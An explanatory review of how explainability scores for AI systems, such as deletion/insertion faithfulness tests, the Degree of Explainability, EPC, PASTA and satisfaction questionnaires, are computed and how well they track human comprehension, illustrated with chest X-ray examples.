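# Explainability scores for AI systems and how to validate them against human comprehension

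## What an explainability score is supposed to measure

An explainability score is a number meant to measure how well people can understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces its outputs. Researchers calculate some scores from the system itself and get others by giving people questionnaires, testing what they have learned about the system, or counting how many of its mistakes they catch. These scores are in demand because engineers do not write the rules a modern neural network uses to read an X-ray. Training on examples produces the network's millions of numerical settings, and nobody can find the reason for an output just by looking at them. Hospitals, regulators and developers want assurance that the people relying on a system can follow what it does, and a number is easy to compare and write into a contract.

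### Transparency, explainability and faithfulness

An AI tool that reads chest X-rays might flag pneumonia and show the physician a copy of the image with a patch of the lower right lung colored red. The colored copy is an explanation, which here means anything shown to a person that is supposed to account for an output.

Transparency is the availability of information about the tool, including how its makers built it, how well it performs and why it gives the outputs it gives. Explainability is narrower. It is the extent to which the reasons for the tool's outputs can be made understandable to a given group of people, in this case physicians. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the US FDA wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2024, makes a similar distinction and treats explainability as one aspect of transparency. A tool can be transparent overall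 and still have poor explainability. Its maker might publish the training data, the error rates at every hospital and even the network's settings, and the physician would still not know why the tool flagged this patient's image.

Faithfulness is a property of the explanation, and here it means how closely the red patch matches what drove the output. For heatmaps, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which the map should mark every region that substantially influenced the output and no others. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates faithfulness from two things people easily confuse with it: whether the intended reader understands the explanation, and whether the decision was right. For example, the tool can be right about the pneumonia while its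 heatmap misrepresents how it reached that answer.

Researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, as Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles.

An AI system's output can depend on something no physician would consider. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. A network could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital system alone scored 0.861 for detecting pneumonia, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pneumonia model trained on images from both systems scored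 0.931 on new images from the same systems, but only 0.815 at a third. Zech and colleagues could not fully explain the drop, but a model that partly recognizes hospitals would behave this way. If an explanation of such a model's output showed a red patch over the lung, it would be easy to understand and medically plausible, but misleading because it would not show that the model also relied on the hospital.

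*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls a medically sensible look "plausibility", meaning agreement with expert knowledge, and recommends measuring it separately from agreement with the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) provide evidence for this separation in *Attention Without Grounding*. They tested systems that answer questions about chest X-rays in text, covering each image one square at a time (256 squares for most models) and recording how much the answer shifted. In three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the squares that the heatmap marked as hot were if anything slightly less influential than the cool ones (correlations between −0.05 and −0.17). On a second set of images, the correlation was slightly positive but still close to zero. Another system, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time with no image at all, so a heatmap of the image can explain very little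 about its answers.

Plausibility is a poor guide to correctness too. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks at one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions from each, across that hospital and sites in California and Hanoi. They scored every heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest and tested whether that score could separate correct flags from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the heatmap score reached 0.484 and 0.524 for the two networks at the training hospital, compared with 0.646 and 0.660 for the networks' own confidence. In Hanoi, the heatmap score became informative for one network (0.618) and stayed near chance for the other. A physician who trusts a flag because the heatmap highlights a sensible area is therefore using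 a signal that may be informative at one hospital but not at another.

### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution assigns each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. The red patch is an example, shown on a type of heatmap called a saliency map.

A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the pneumonia flag, it could be an edited X-ray that the system no longer flags because the haze at the base of the right lung has been removed.

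A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "The image shows an opacity in the right lower lobe." Language models write such rationales fluently, but fluency is not evidence that the text matches the computation that flagged the image.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that faithfulness is typically necessary but rarely enough, whatever form the explanation takes. For example, a counterfactual can describe the model perfectly but be useless because it involves changing the patient's age. They allow an exception for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

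### Why nobody can read explainability off a model

An engineer can't look up a model's explainability the way they can look up its file size. People have still tended to measure it by counting terms, reasoning that short decision trees and formulas with few terms are easy to follow. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) thought this relied too heavily on "you'll know it when you see it". Counting terms gives no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples, or to tell whether two applications need the same kind of explainability.

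*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats interpretability, roughly what this report calls explainability, as a latent property that nobody can set or measure directly. A designer can set the number of inputs or decide whether users see the model's formula. A researcher can then observe whether people predict the model's output, follow its advice or catch its errors. Explainability is supposed to connect those design choices to how people behave.

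Their experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, show what can go wrong when researchers don't observe people using a model. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a pricing model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers compared the groups on cases where the models predicted identical prices. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its formula hidden, even though following them more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments. Participants also priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who could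 see a formula corrected that price less than people who could not.

Too much information seems to have caused the problem, since the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a line of text pointing out the odd layout. These results make it even harder to justify a single score per model. People shown a formula with few terms were better at predicting the model, followed it about as much, and were worse at catching its worst error, and the added line of text was enough to change that last result.

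The count of terms still has some value, because people predicted the model better when it had fewer terms, provided they could see the formula. But the count only predicts how well people will understand a model, so it needs to be checked against how well they do.

The effect of an explanation depends on the model, the explanation, the person and the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a bedside decision leaves little time to absorb an explanation, while a scientist may have hours, and that experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a benefit specifically for physicians who were not experts in the task. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a 2026 user study, clinicians said attributions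 improved their understanding somewhat more than counterfactuals or rules did, and their answers also varied by case. These were self-reports, though, and *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one study in which clinicians' actual comprehension often differed from their own assessment of it.

So a score of 0.8 for the X-ray tool is incomplete unless we also state who will use the explanation and for what. A radiologist at a workstation, an emergency physician at three in the morning, and an engineer checking whether the model relies on clues about which hospital took the image all see the same red patch, but they need different things from it.

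### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations by how closely each test resembles real use, and most later work has kept their scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users doing the real task. If the tool is for diagnosis, doctors use it to diagnose, and the researcher checks whether the explanation helped them, for example, identify errors better. The evaluation still counts as application-grounded if experts do a shortened or partial version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task.

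Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one, so lay people can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will output for a new input (a simulation test), or say what would have to change for the output to change. For example, in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) had 4,302 online workers classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. They found that explanations improved performance. The study tested lay people reading written reports, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for radiologists reading images.

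Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of terms in an explanation or the result of a faithfulness test, and uses it as a proxy for the quantity that matters.

| Level | Who does what | Scores that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users do the real task or part of it | Share of the tool's wrong outputs that physicians reject or correct |
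| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | Simulation tests and other comprehension tests |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody; the researcher runs a calculation | Computed scores, including faithfulness and simplicity |

Two kinds of score don't fit neatly into the table. Questionnaires can go on either of the levels that involve people, depending on who fills them in, but they collect opinions about understanding, whereas tests collect right and wrong answers. Scores from language models that take a comprehension test in place of human readers belong on the bottom level, because they don't measure any person's understanding.

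Limited resources push researchers away from tests with experts and toward automated measures. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study with cardiovascular professionals, describes tests with experts on real tasks as especially well suited to medicine, but scarce because of the resources they require. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider automated evaluation most appropriate when the measure has already been validated, for instance in experiments with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues want such validation to be routine, with every automated measure treated as a hypothesis about a particular task. Current practice is far from this. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 11.8% had run a user study.

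### How often researchers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count the papers that included a human study. With a research librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of academic papers. A broad search found 18,254 papers that used the abbreviation XAI or had a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". A narrower search kept the 253 in which "human", "user" or a close variant came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these papers. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the remaining 237 contained a human study of some kind, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

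The figure is best read as a minimum. The narrower search does not accept the phrase "user study" or include the words "participants" or "clinicians". It would have missed the apartment-pricing paper, which had 3,800 participants, because the abstract contains no qualifying pair of words. It would also have missed any paper that describes its human study only in the main text, and it excluded workshop papers by design. Nora Smith, the librarian, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that whether a paper used human evaluators "gets messy real fast". The denominator also includes some work, such as explanations meant for scientific discovery, that arguably needs no user study.

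Suh and colleagues considered that their search might be off by a factor of ten, which would put the share of papers with user evaluations at 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues got 11% by having a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model's answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user evaluations in 20%. The true share at the main conferences is therefore probably closer to 10% or 20% than to 1%. That is still much lower than the share of the 617 papers that claimed a faithfulness test, which was 56%.

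Some human studies are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many evaluations only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the system explainable.

A hospital choosing between two X-ray tools with advertised explainability scores needs to know whether physicians understand the higher-scoring tool better. It also needs to know whether the score would remain reliable if buyers required a certain score and developers' sales depended on meeting it.

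## Scores calculated without testing people

A computed score is an explainability score that a program calculates from the model and its explanations, without testing people. Most of these scores measure one property, such as the faithfulness of a heatmap. A few are meant to measure explainability as a whole, and their designers have tried to show that the scores correspond to human comprehension.

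### Removing what the explanation highlights

Most faithfulness scores for attributions are based on the idea that if the highlighted part of the input drove the output, removing it should change the output.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defines two such scores for image heatmaps. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records the probability that the model gives to its original answer after each step. The score is the area under the curve of that probability plotted against the fraction of pixels removed. A good heatmap makes the probability fall early, so a low area is better. For the insertion score, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a high area is better.

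For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They also proposed two faithfulness scores. If p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, then:

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the highlighted part)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(highlighted part alone)

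High comprehensiveness means that the model needed the highlighted part. For sufficiency, lower is better, and a value near zero means that the highlighted part was almost enough by itself. When an explanation gives every word a weight instead of highlighting a passage, DeYoung and colleagues calculate each score using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the scores behave. Suppose the pneumonia tool's X-ray has four parts: a hazy patch in the right lung, a corner label that identifies the hospital, the heart, and the left lung.

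| What the model sees | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.90 |
| Everything except the patch | 0.60 |
| Everything except the label | 0.35 |
| Heart and left lung only | 0.20 |
| Left lung only | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Patch only | 0.30 |
| Label only | 0.55 |
| Patch and label | 0.85 |
| Patch, label and heart | 0.88 |

A heatmap that highlights only the patch has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. One that highlights only the label does better on both measures, with 0.55 and 0.35. Highlighting both the patch and the label gives 0.70 and 0.05, which is close to ideal.

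For the curves, suppose the first heatmap ranks the parts in the order patch, label, heart, left lung, and the second puts the label first. Deleting parts in the first order lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and finally 0.10. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.36. The second heatmap has an area of 0.30, which is better because lower is better for deletion. Insertion, starting here from an empty image, gives 0.63 for the first heatmap and 0.70 for the second. Higher is better for insertion, so the second heatmap again scores better.

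Most physicians would prefer the heatmap that marks the lung as most important. Petsiuk and colleagues consider this preference a reason to keep people out of the evaluation. They give the example of a model that recognizes a car partly by the road under it. A heatmap that marks the road is correct about that model, but scoring it against a hand-drawn box around the car would count the road as a mistake.

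*ERASER* shows the same split. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which are numbers the network assigns to words, with LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, compared with 0.058 for randomly chosen words).

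A good deletion score is evidence about the model, but not about whether a physician would understand a red square over a corner label.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing pixels from an X-ray leaves a gray hole that doesn't appear in the ordinary X-rays a network was trained on. The output may then change because the network lost evidence or because the input is unusual. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) identifies this as a basic problem with insertion and deletion tests.

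The score also depends on how researchers choose to fill the hidden parts of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues make a different, defensible choice for each test. For insertion, restoring an oval region onto a plain background may lead a classifier to report a balloon, so they start from a blurred image, which has fewer artificial edges. For deletion, they fill the holes with a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contained.

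*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduces a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Researchers use an explanation method's heatmaps to delete the most important pixels, say the top 30%, from every image in the dataset. They then train a new model on the altered images and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on images with deleted pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than the model's unfamiliarity with missing pixels. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it requires five training runs for each explanation method at each level of removal.

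Retraining also changes what the score measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR tests a series of new models, so its score reflects which features matter in the dataset more than it reflects the model being explained. In the X-ray example, suppose the patch and the label each carry enough information for the diagnosis. If the researcher deletes every label and retrains, the new model learns to use the patch and its accuracy stays high. The heatmap that marked the label then gets a poor score, even though it correctly showed what the original model used. The ROAR paper notes that when features are completely redundant, accuracy might not drop until all of them are removed.

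*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR and a related score called ROAD favor blurrier heatmaps. In a small demonstration in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, using a dataset of tiny photographs, two methods with smooth maps scored slightly higher than the paper's own method. The gap closed when the researchers smoothed their own maps.

*XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods on models whose mechanism is known in advance. Evaluators can therefore compare the attributions with a correct answer, but only for models built for this purpose.

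*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applies the same set of faithfulness metrics to many attribution methods, on both images and text and across several kinds of network. This makes results easier to compare, but the metrics can still rank the methods differently. On five of the seven datasets in *ERASER*, for example, comprehensiveness ranks simple gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes in each word) above attention, and sufficiency reverses the order, though the margins are small.

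A vendor that reports only one faithfulness score may have picked the one that makes its explanations look best. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that developers can also improve comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the model's accuracy.

### Scores for counterfactuals and for simplicity

A counterfactual doesn't rank the parts of the input, so it needs other scores. A second invented model, which estimates pneumonia risk from temperature, white cell count, oxygen level and age, can illustrate four common ones. An attribution method gives these four inputs 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the credit for flagging a patient with a temperature of 39.5 °C and a white cell count of 15. Two counterfactuals would each remove the flag. One lowers the temperature to 36.5 °C, and the other lowers it to 38.0 °C and the white cell count to 11.

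- Sparsity is the number of inputs that change. Fewer is better.
- Proximity is the total size of the changes. To add degrees to cell counts, the program divides each change by the typical spread of that input, here 1 degree and 4 units of white cell count. Smaller is better.
- Closeness to the data is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real patient in the training data. A short distance means that such a patient could plausibly exist.
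- Completeness is how much of what mattered to the output the counterfactual covers. One way to calculate it is to add up the credit that belongs to the changed inputs.

| | Temperature only | Temperature and white cells |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1 | 2 |
| Proximity | 3.0 | 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 |
| Distance to nearest real patient (invented) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Completeness | 40% | 70% |

The first counterfactual is sparser, but the second scores better on every other measure. No formula can determine which one a physician would learn more from. The first is easier to remember, but it describes a patient with a normal temperature and a very high white cell count, which may be an unusual combination.

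These scores also inherit the weaknesses of their inputs. A completeness score is only as reliable as the attribution it is based on. Proximity can be badly misleading for images. Tiny changes spread over thousands of pixels can flip a network's answer while the picture looks the same to a person, and a counterfactual made this way would have excellent proximity but explain nothing.

Simplicity scores have a similar problem. One way to measure simplicity is to sort the inputs by importance, ignoring plus and minus signs, and count how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. In the example, the first three inputs carry 40%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 90%, so the count is three out of four. A heatmap that put all its weight on one random pixel would get a count of one, the best possible. The apartment-pricing experiments also showed that people may not use a simple explanation well even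 when it is accurate.

### The Degree of Explainability

Each score described so far measures one property of one kind of explanation. In *An objective metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2023) propose a single score, the Degree of Explainability (DoX), intended to work for any system whose explanatory material can be put into words.

The score is based on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that to explain something is to answer a question with the intention of making someone understand. A program can't measure intention, so Sovrano and Vitali instead treat a text as more explainable the more basic questions it can answer about the relevant topics. They observe that an explanation usually answers more than the question asked. If someone asks how you are and you say "I am good", you have answered but explained nothing. If you add that you are happy because a journal accepted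 your paper, you have also answered the basic questions "why?" and "what happened?".

The calculation has five steps.

1. Someone lists the topics that need explaining. For a heart disease predictor, these might include the risk itself and the factors that contribute to it.
2. A program breaks the text into small statements, which Sovrano and Vitali call details, each roughly a single clause.
3. The program combines every topic with every basic question, such as "what", "why", "how" and "when", along with longer forms such as "what is the reason". This produces questions like "Why angina?"
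4. A language model turns each question and each detail into a list of numbers, and the program measures how similar the two lists are. The result, called pertinence, estimates how well the detail answers the question. The program drops details below a threshold (0.15 in their experiments) and near-duplicates.
5. The program adds up the pertinence of the remaining details for each question and averages across topics and questions.

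In symbols, let p(d, q, a) be the pertinence of detail d to question q about topic a, and let t be the threshold. The total for one question about one topic is:

P(q, a) = sum of p(d, q, a) over all details d about a for which p(d, q, a) ≥ t

The final score, which they call the average DoX, is the average of P(q, a) over every topic and every question.

Sovrano and Vitali use the example of a sentence explaining that aspirin treats pain and inflammation because it inhibits the production of prostaglandins. The topics are aspirin, pain, inflammation and prostaglandins, the questions are "why" and "how", and the pertinence threshold is 0.5. After the program removes duplicates, two details about aspirin remain. Their made-up pertinence values are 0.8 and 0.6 for "why" and 0.6 and 0.8 for "how", which add up to 1.4 for each question. Prostaglandins gets 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.7. The details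 about pain and inflammation fall below the threshold, so those topics score 0. The overall score is the average across the four topics, (1.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.525.

The formula adds up details, so longer texts tend to score higher and the score has no maximum. Sovrano and Vitali chose a sum because an average would not have let them compare a small collection of text with a large one. The formula also does not check whether the text is true. A fluent but false account of why the tool flagged an X-ray could score as well as a true one, and Sovrano and Vitali say that DoX always needs a companion measure of correctness.

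#### What the experiments tested

Sovrano and Vitali tried DoX on two systems. One predicts heart disease and shows how much each of the patient's measurements contributed. The other decides on loan applications and lists the factors an applicant would have to change. In the first experiment, they calculated DoX with and without the explanation on the page. With one language model, the explanation raised DoX from 0.34 to 0.79 for the heart system and from 0.22 to 0.83 for the loan system. With another, it raised DoX from 0.24 to 0.61 and from 0.19 to 0.63, respectively.

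The direction of that result was almost guaranteed, because the topics were the ones that the systems and their explanations addressed. The full pages therefore covered all of the topics, while the pages without explanations covered fewer than half. *How to Quantify the Degree of Explainability* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2022) used only this kind of comparison, while the later paper also tests people.

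The 192 participants came from two user studies that the researchers had published earlier. In the loan study, 103 people recruited online answered a seven-question quiz. The ordinary page, which 51 of them saw, showed the decision and its explanation. The other 52 could also click on terms to open short overviews, which drew on 58 web pages about credit and related subjects. In the heart study, 89 students at an Italian university answered an 18-question quiz using one of four versions of the system, with about 20 students per version. One version was the ordinary page. The other three added material from 103 web pages, most of them from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, either as a very long document or through interactive tools.

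With the first language model, the added material raised DoX from 0.50 to 7.45 for loans and from 0.17 to 8.65 for heart disease. Participants with more material also did better on the quiz. The difference was statistically significant for the loan system (p = 0.007) and for all three expanded versions of the heart system (p between 0.0002 and 0.02).

But these comparisons used only the questions whose answers were missing from the ordinary page, which were five of the seven loan questions and 15 of the 18 heart questions. The results show that people answer more questions correctly when they have access to the answers. This is worth confirming, since people can miss answers in a long document, but it is a weak test of a measure of explainability.

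The content of the quiz is a bigger problem. The heart questions in the comparison include "What is LDL?" and "What is a Thallium stress test?". The comparison left out the three questions that the ordinary page could answer, which were about the predictor's result for a particular patient, such as which factors led to the medium risk. The heart study therefore measured how much participants had learned about heart disease, and hardly tested whether they understood why the model gave its output. The loan quiz was slightly more relevant to the system, with one question in the comparison about known problems with the bank's technology. A page about cholesterol can raise DoX even if it doesn't explain why the system flagged a patient.

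Sovrano and Vitali also checked whether DoX and quiz scores rise together. The three correlations they calculated were between 0.55 and 0.63, but none was statistically significant (p-values from 0.28 to 0.38). With only four data points, the results are compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

They write early in the paper that their results "clearly and undoubtedly" support DoX as a measure of explainability. In the discussion, they write more cautiously that DoX should not completely replace user studies. They recommend it as an early check, arguing that a design with a low score is unlikely to do well with users later. That use seems reasonable. A hospital could list the topics that the X-ray tool's documentation should cover, and a very low score would suggest that something is missing. A high score would be much harder to interpret. The three expanded versions of the heart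 system had the same DoX because they drew on the same text, even though one was a document of more than 50 printed pages and another let students type in their own questions.

### Two scores checked against human judgments

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, return to removing inputs, but they remove from both ends of the ranking. Their coefficient, EPC, compares how well the model performs on its most important inputs with how well it performs on its least important ones:

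EPC(k) = (k / 100) × (A − B) / C

Here A is the model's performance without the k% of inputs that the explanation ranks lowest, B is its performance with only those inputs, and C is its performance on the full input. Suppose k is 80 and the model's accuracy is 0.90 on the full input, 0.85 with only the top 20% of inputs, and 0.40 with only the bottom 80%. Then EPC(80) = 0.8 × 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.40. An explanation that separated the inputs perfectly would get 0.80.

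To get one number, they calculate EPC for k from 0 to 100 and measure the area between that curve and the ideal line k / 100:

E = 1 − (area between the line and the curve) / 50

The 50 is the area under the ideal line, so an explanation that follows the line scores 1. The score can go above 1 when removing unhelpful inputs makes a weak model more accurate. On one handwriting model with 0.53 accuracy, the best explanation method scored 1.77. Oliva and Lago-Fernández therefore compare scores only between explanation methods applied to the same model, so a hospital could not use E to choose between two X-ray tools.

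The "human-centered" part has two checks. The first used a model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. For each explanation method, the researchers found the words that it regularly ranked among the five most or five least relevant in a review. They compared these rankings with AFINN, a list of English words that people had rated from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). Integrated Gradients had both the highest E (0.92) and the highest correlation with the list (0.65). The other three methods had an E of about 0.80 and correlations between 0.58 and 0.61. Two of the four methods are equivalent on this model, so the agreement between E and the correlations is based on three distinct cases.

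The second check used photographs in which people had drawn a box around the main object. The researchers took the 1% of pixel values that each method ranked highest and calculated what share fell inside the box. They also calculated E in two ways, replacing removed pixels either with a constant value or with a blur.

| Explanation method | E, constant value | E, blur | Top 1% inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
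| Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Linear Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

When pixels are replaced with blur, the methods rank nearly the same by E as by overlap with the boxes. When they are replaced with a constant value, Grad-CAM, which has the least overlap, moves from last place to first. Oliva and Lago-Fernández argue that blur is fairer because most of the methods pick out scattered pixels, and replacing those with a constant fills the image with artificial speckle, whereas Grad-CAM marks large smooth regions. The argument is plausible and fits what other researchers have found about removal. The agreement with human annotations therefore depends on a technical setting that a buyer would probably never hear about.

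One of the researchers' own examples shows why a box is a poor test of faithfulness. In a photograph of a parachutist, Grad-CAM's top pixels were all in the blue sky, outside the box. Yet the model, given only those pixels, still assigned the parachute label a probability of 0.96. It had apparently learned to associate blue sky with parachutes, a shortcut that an explanation should reveal.

For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) trained 24 annotators to rate heatmaps and lists of the concepts a model recognized in an image. The annotators gave about 633,000 ratings covering 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods, with five ratings for each explanation on each question. They said whether the explanation matched how they would explain the answer themselves, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand,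 and whether people of different ages and cultures would understand it. Two further questions asked how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image.

The researchers then trained a program to predict the ratings. An existing vision-language model converts the explanation into numbers, and a small network turns those numbers into a predicted rating, called the PASTA score. They tested the program on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data.

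The PASTA score's predictions were moderately good for the first question, with a rank correlation of about 0.50 with the annotators' most common rating. A single annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the same benchmark, though that figure is probably somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote helps determine the most common rating. For "Is the explanation easy to understand?", the PASTA score's correlation was at most 0.25, against 0.72 for a single annotator. The score therefore falls further behind people on ease of understanding, which is closer to explainability, than on the first question. The gap was widest for the two questions about altered images.

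A more basic limit is that the program calculates the score from the explanation's appearance and the label, without examining how the model reached its answer. An equally attractive heatmap from a different model would get the same score. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using PASTA alongside a faithfulness measure. When they optimized heatmaps for the PASTA score alone, the heatmaps began to highlight invented regions and leave out others. In one example, the PASTA score rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033.

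Each of the three scores has some claim to human validation, but the people involved did very different tasks. For DoX, participants took a quiz with right and wrong answers, mostly about heart disease and credit. For the EPC score, the people who rated the words and drew the boxes never saw an explanation. For PASTA, annotators looked at explanations and gave their opinions. Nobody in these studies had to predict a model's output on a new case or notice that an output was wrong.

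## Questionnaires that ask people whether they understood

The PASTA score imitates people's opinions of explanations. Many researchers collect such opinions directly, with a questionnaire after people have used a system. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies and found that the half that were purely quantitative relied heavily on questions with a fixed set of answers.

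### How answers become a score

Most of these questionnaires use Likert scales. People mark how much they agree with a series of statements, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher adds up or averages the numbers. Using several statements reduces the effect of misreading any one of them and lets researchers check the answers against each other.

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a typical example. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as how far users feel they understand the system. They wrote nine statements based on qualities from the psychological literature, such as completeness and sufficient detail. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. On a scale from −1 to 1, average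 agreement that the statements belonged ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, close to the recommended minimum of 0.50.

Hoffman and colleagues dropped one statement from their questionnaire because many of the judges found it confusing. It was about irrelevant details, and it was the only statement where agreeing counted against the explanation. On the final version, someone who agrees with everything out of politeness gives the explanation the highest possible score.

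Here are the eight remaining statements, in shortened form, with invented answers from a physician who has used the pneumonia tool.

| Statement | Answer |
|---|---|
| I understand how the tool works | 5 |
| The explanation is satisfying | 5 |
| It has enough detail | 4 |
| It seems complete | 4 |
| It tells me how to use the tool | 5 |
| It is useful to my goals | 4 |
| It shows me how accurate the tool is | 2 |
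| It lets me judge when to trust the tool | 2 |

This physician can't tell when to trust the tool, yet the average score still looks good, at 31 / 8 = 3.9.

Researchers usually report how consistent the answers are, using a number called Cronbach's alpha. It is high when people who agree strongly with one statement also tend to agree strongly with the others. If the answers to each statement are about equally spread out, then for k statements with an average correlation of r between pairs:

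alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Eight statements with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.89. Sixteen statements with the same average correlation have an alpha of 0.94, so a questionnaire can look more reliable just because it is longer. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for their scale, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports 0.746. Researchers usually treat values above about 0.7 as acceptable.

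A high alpha means that the statements measure something in common, but it doesn't identify what they measure. People who overestimate their driving ability would probably answer eight questions about it very consistently.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones by having eight volunteers rate explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The good ones got an average total of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 42.75 is also puzzling, because the scale has eight statements worth up to 5 points each, so the maximum is 40. This is weak evidence for a scale that researchers still use. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, rewords the eight statements to refer to a trained model.

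### The System Causability Scale

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) presents a ten-statement scale modeled on a popular questionnaire about whether software is easy to use. The scale is intended as a quick measure of "causability", their term for how well an explanation gives a particular user a causal understanding of an output. One statement is "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality." Others cover whether the user could change the level of detail, needed support, or received the explanation in good time.

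The score is the sum of the ten answers divided by 50. In one example, a doctor's answers about a well-known heart disease risk calculator added up to 43, giving a score of 0.86.

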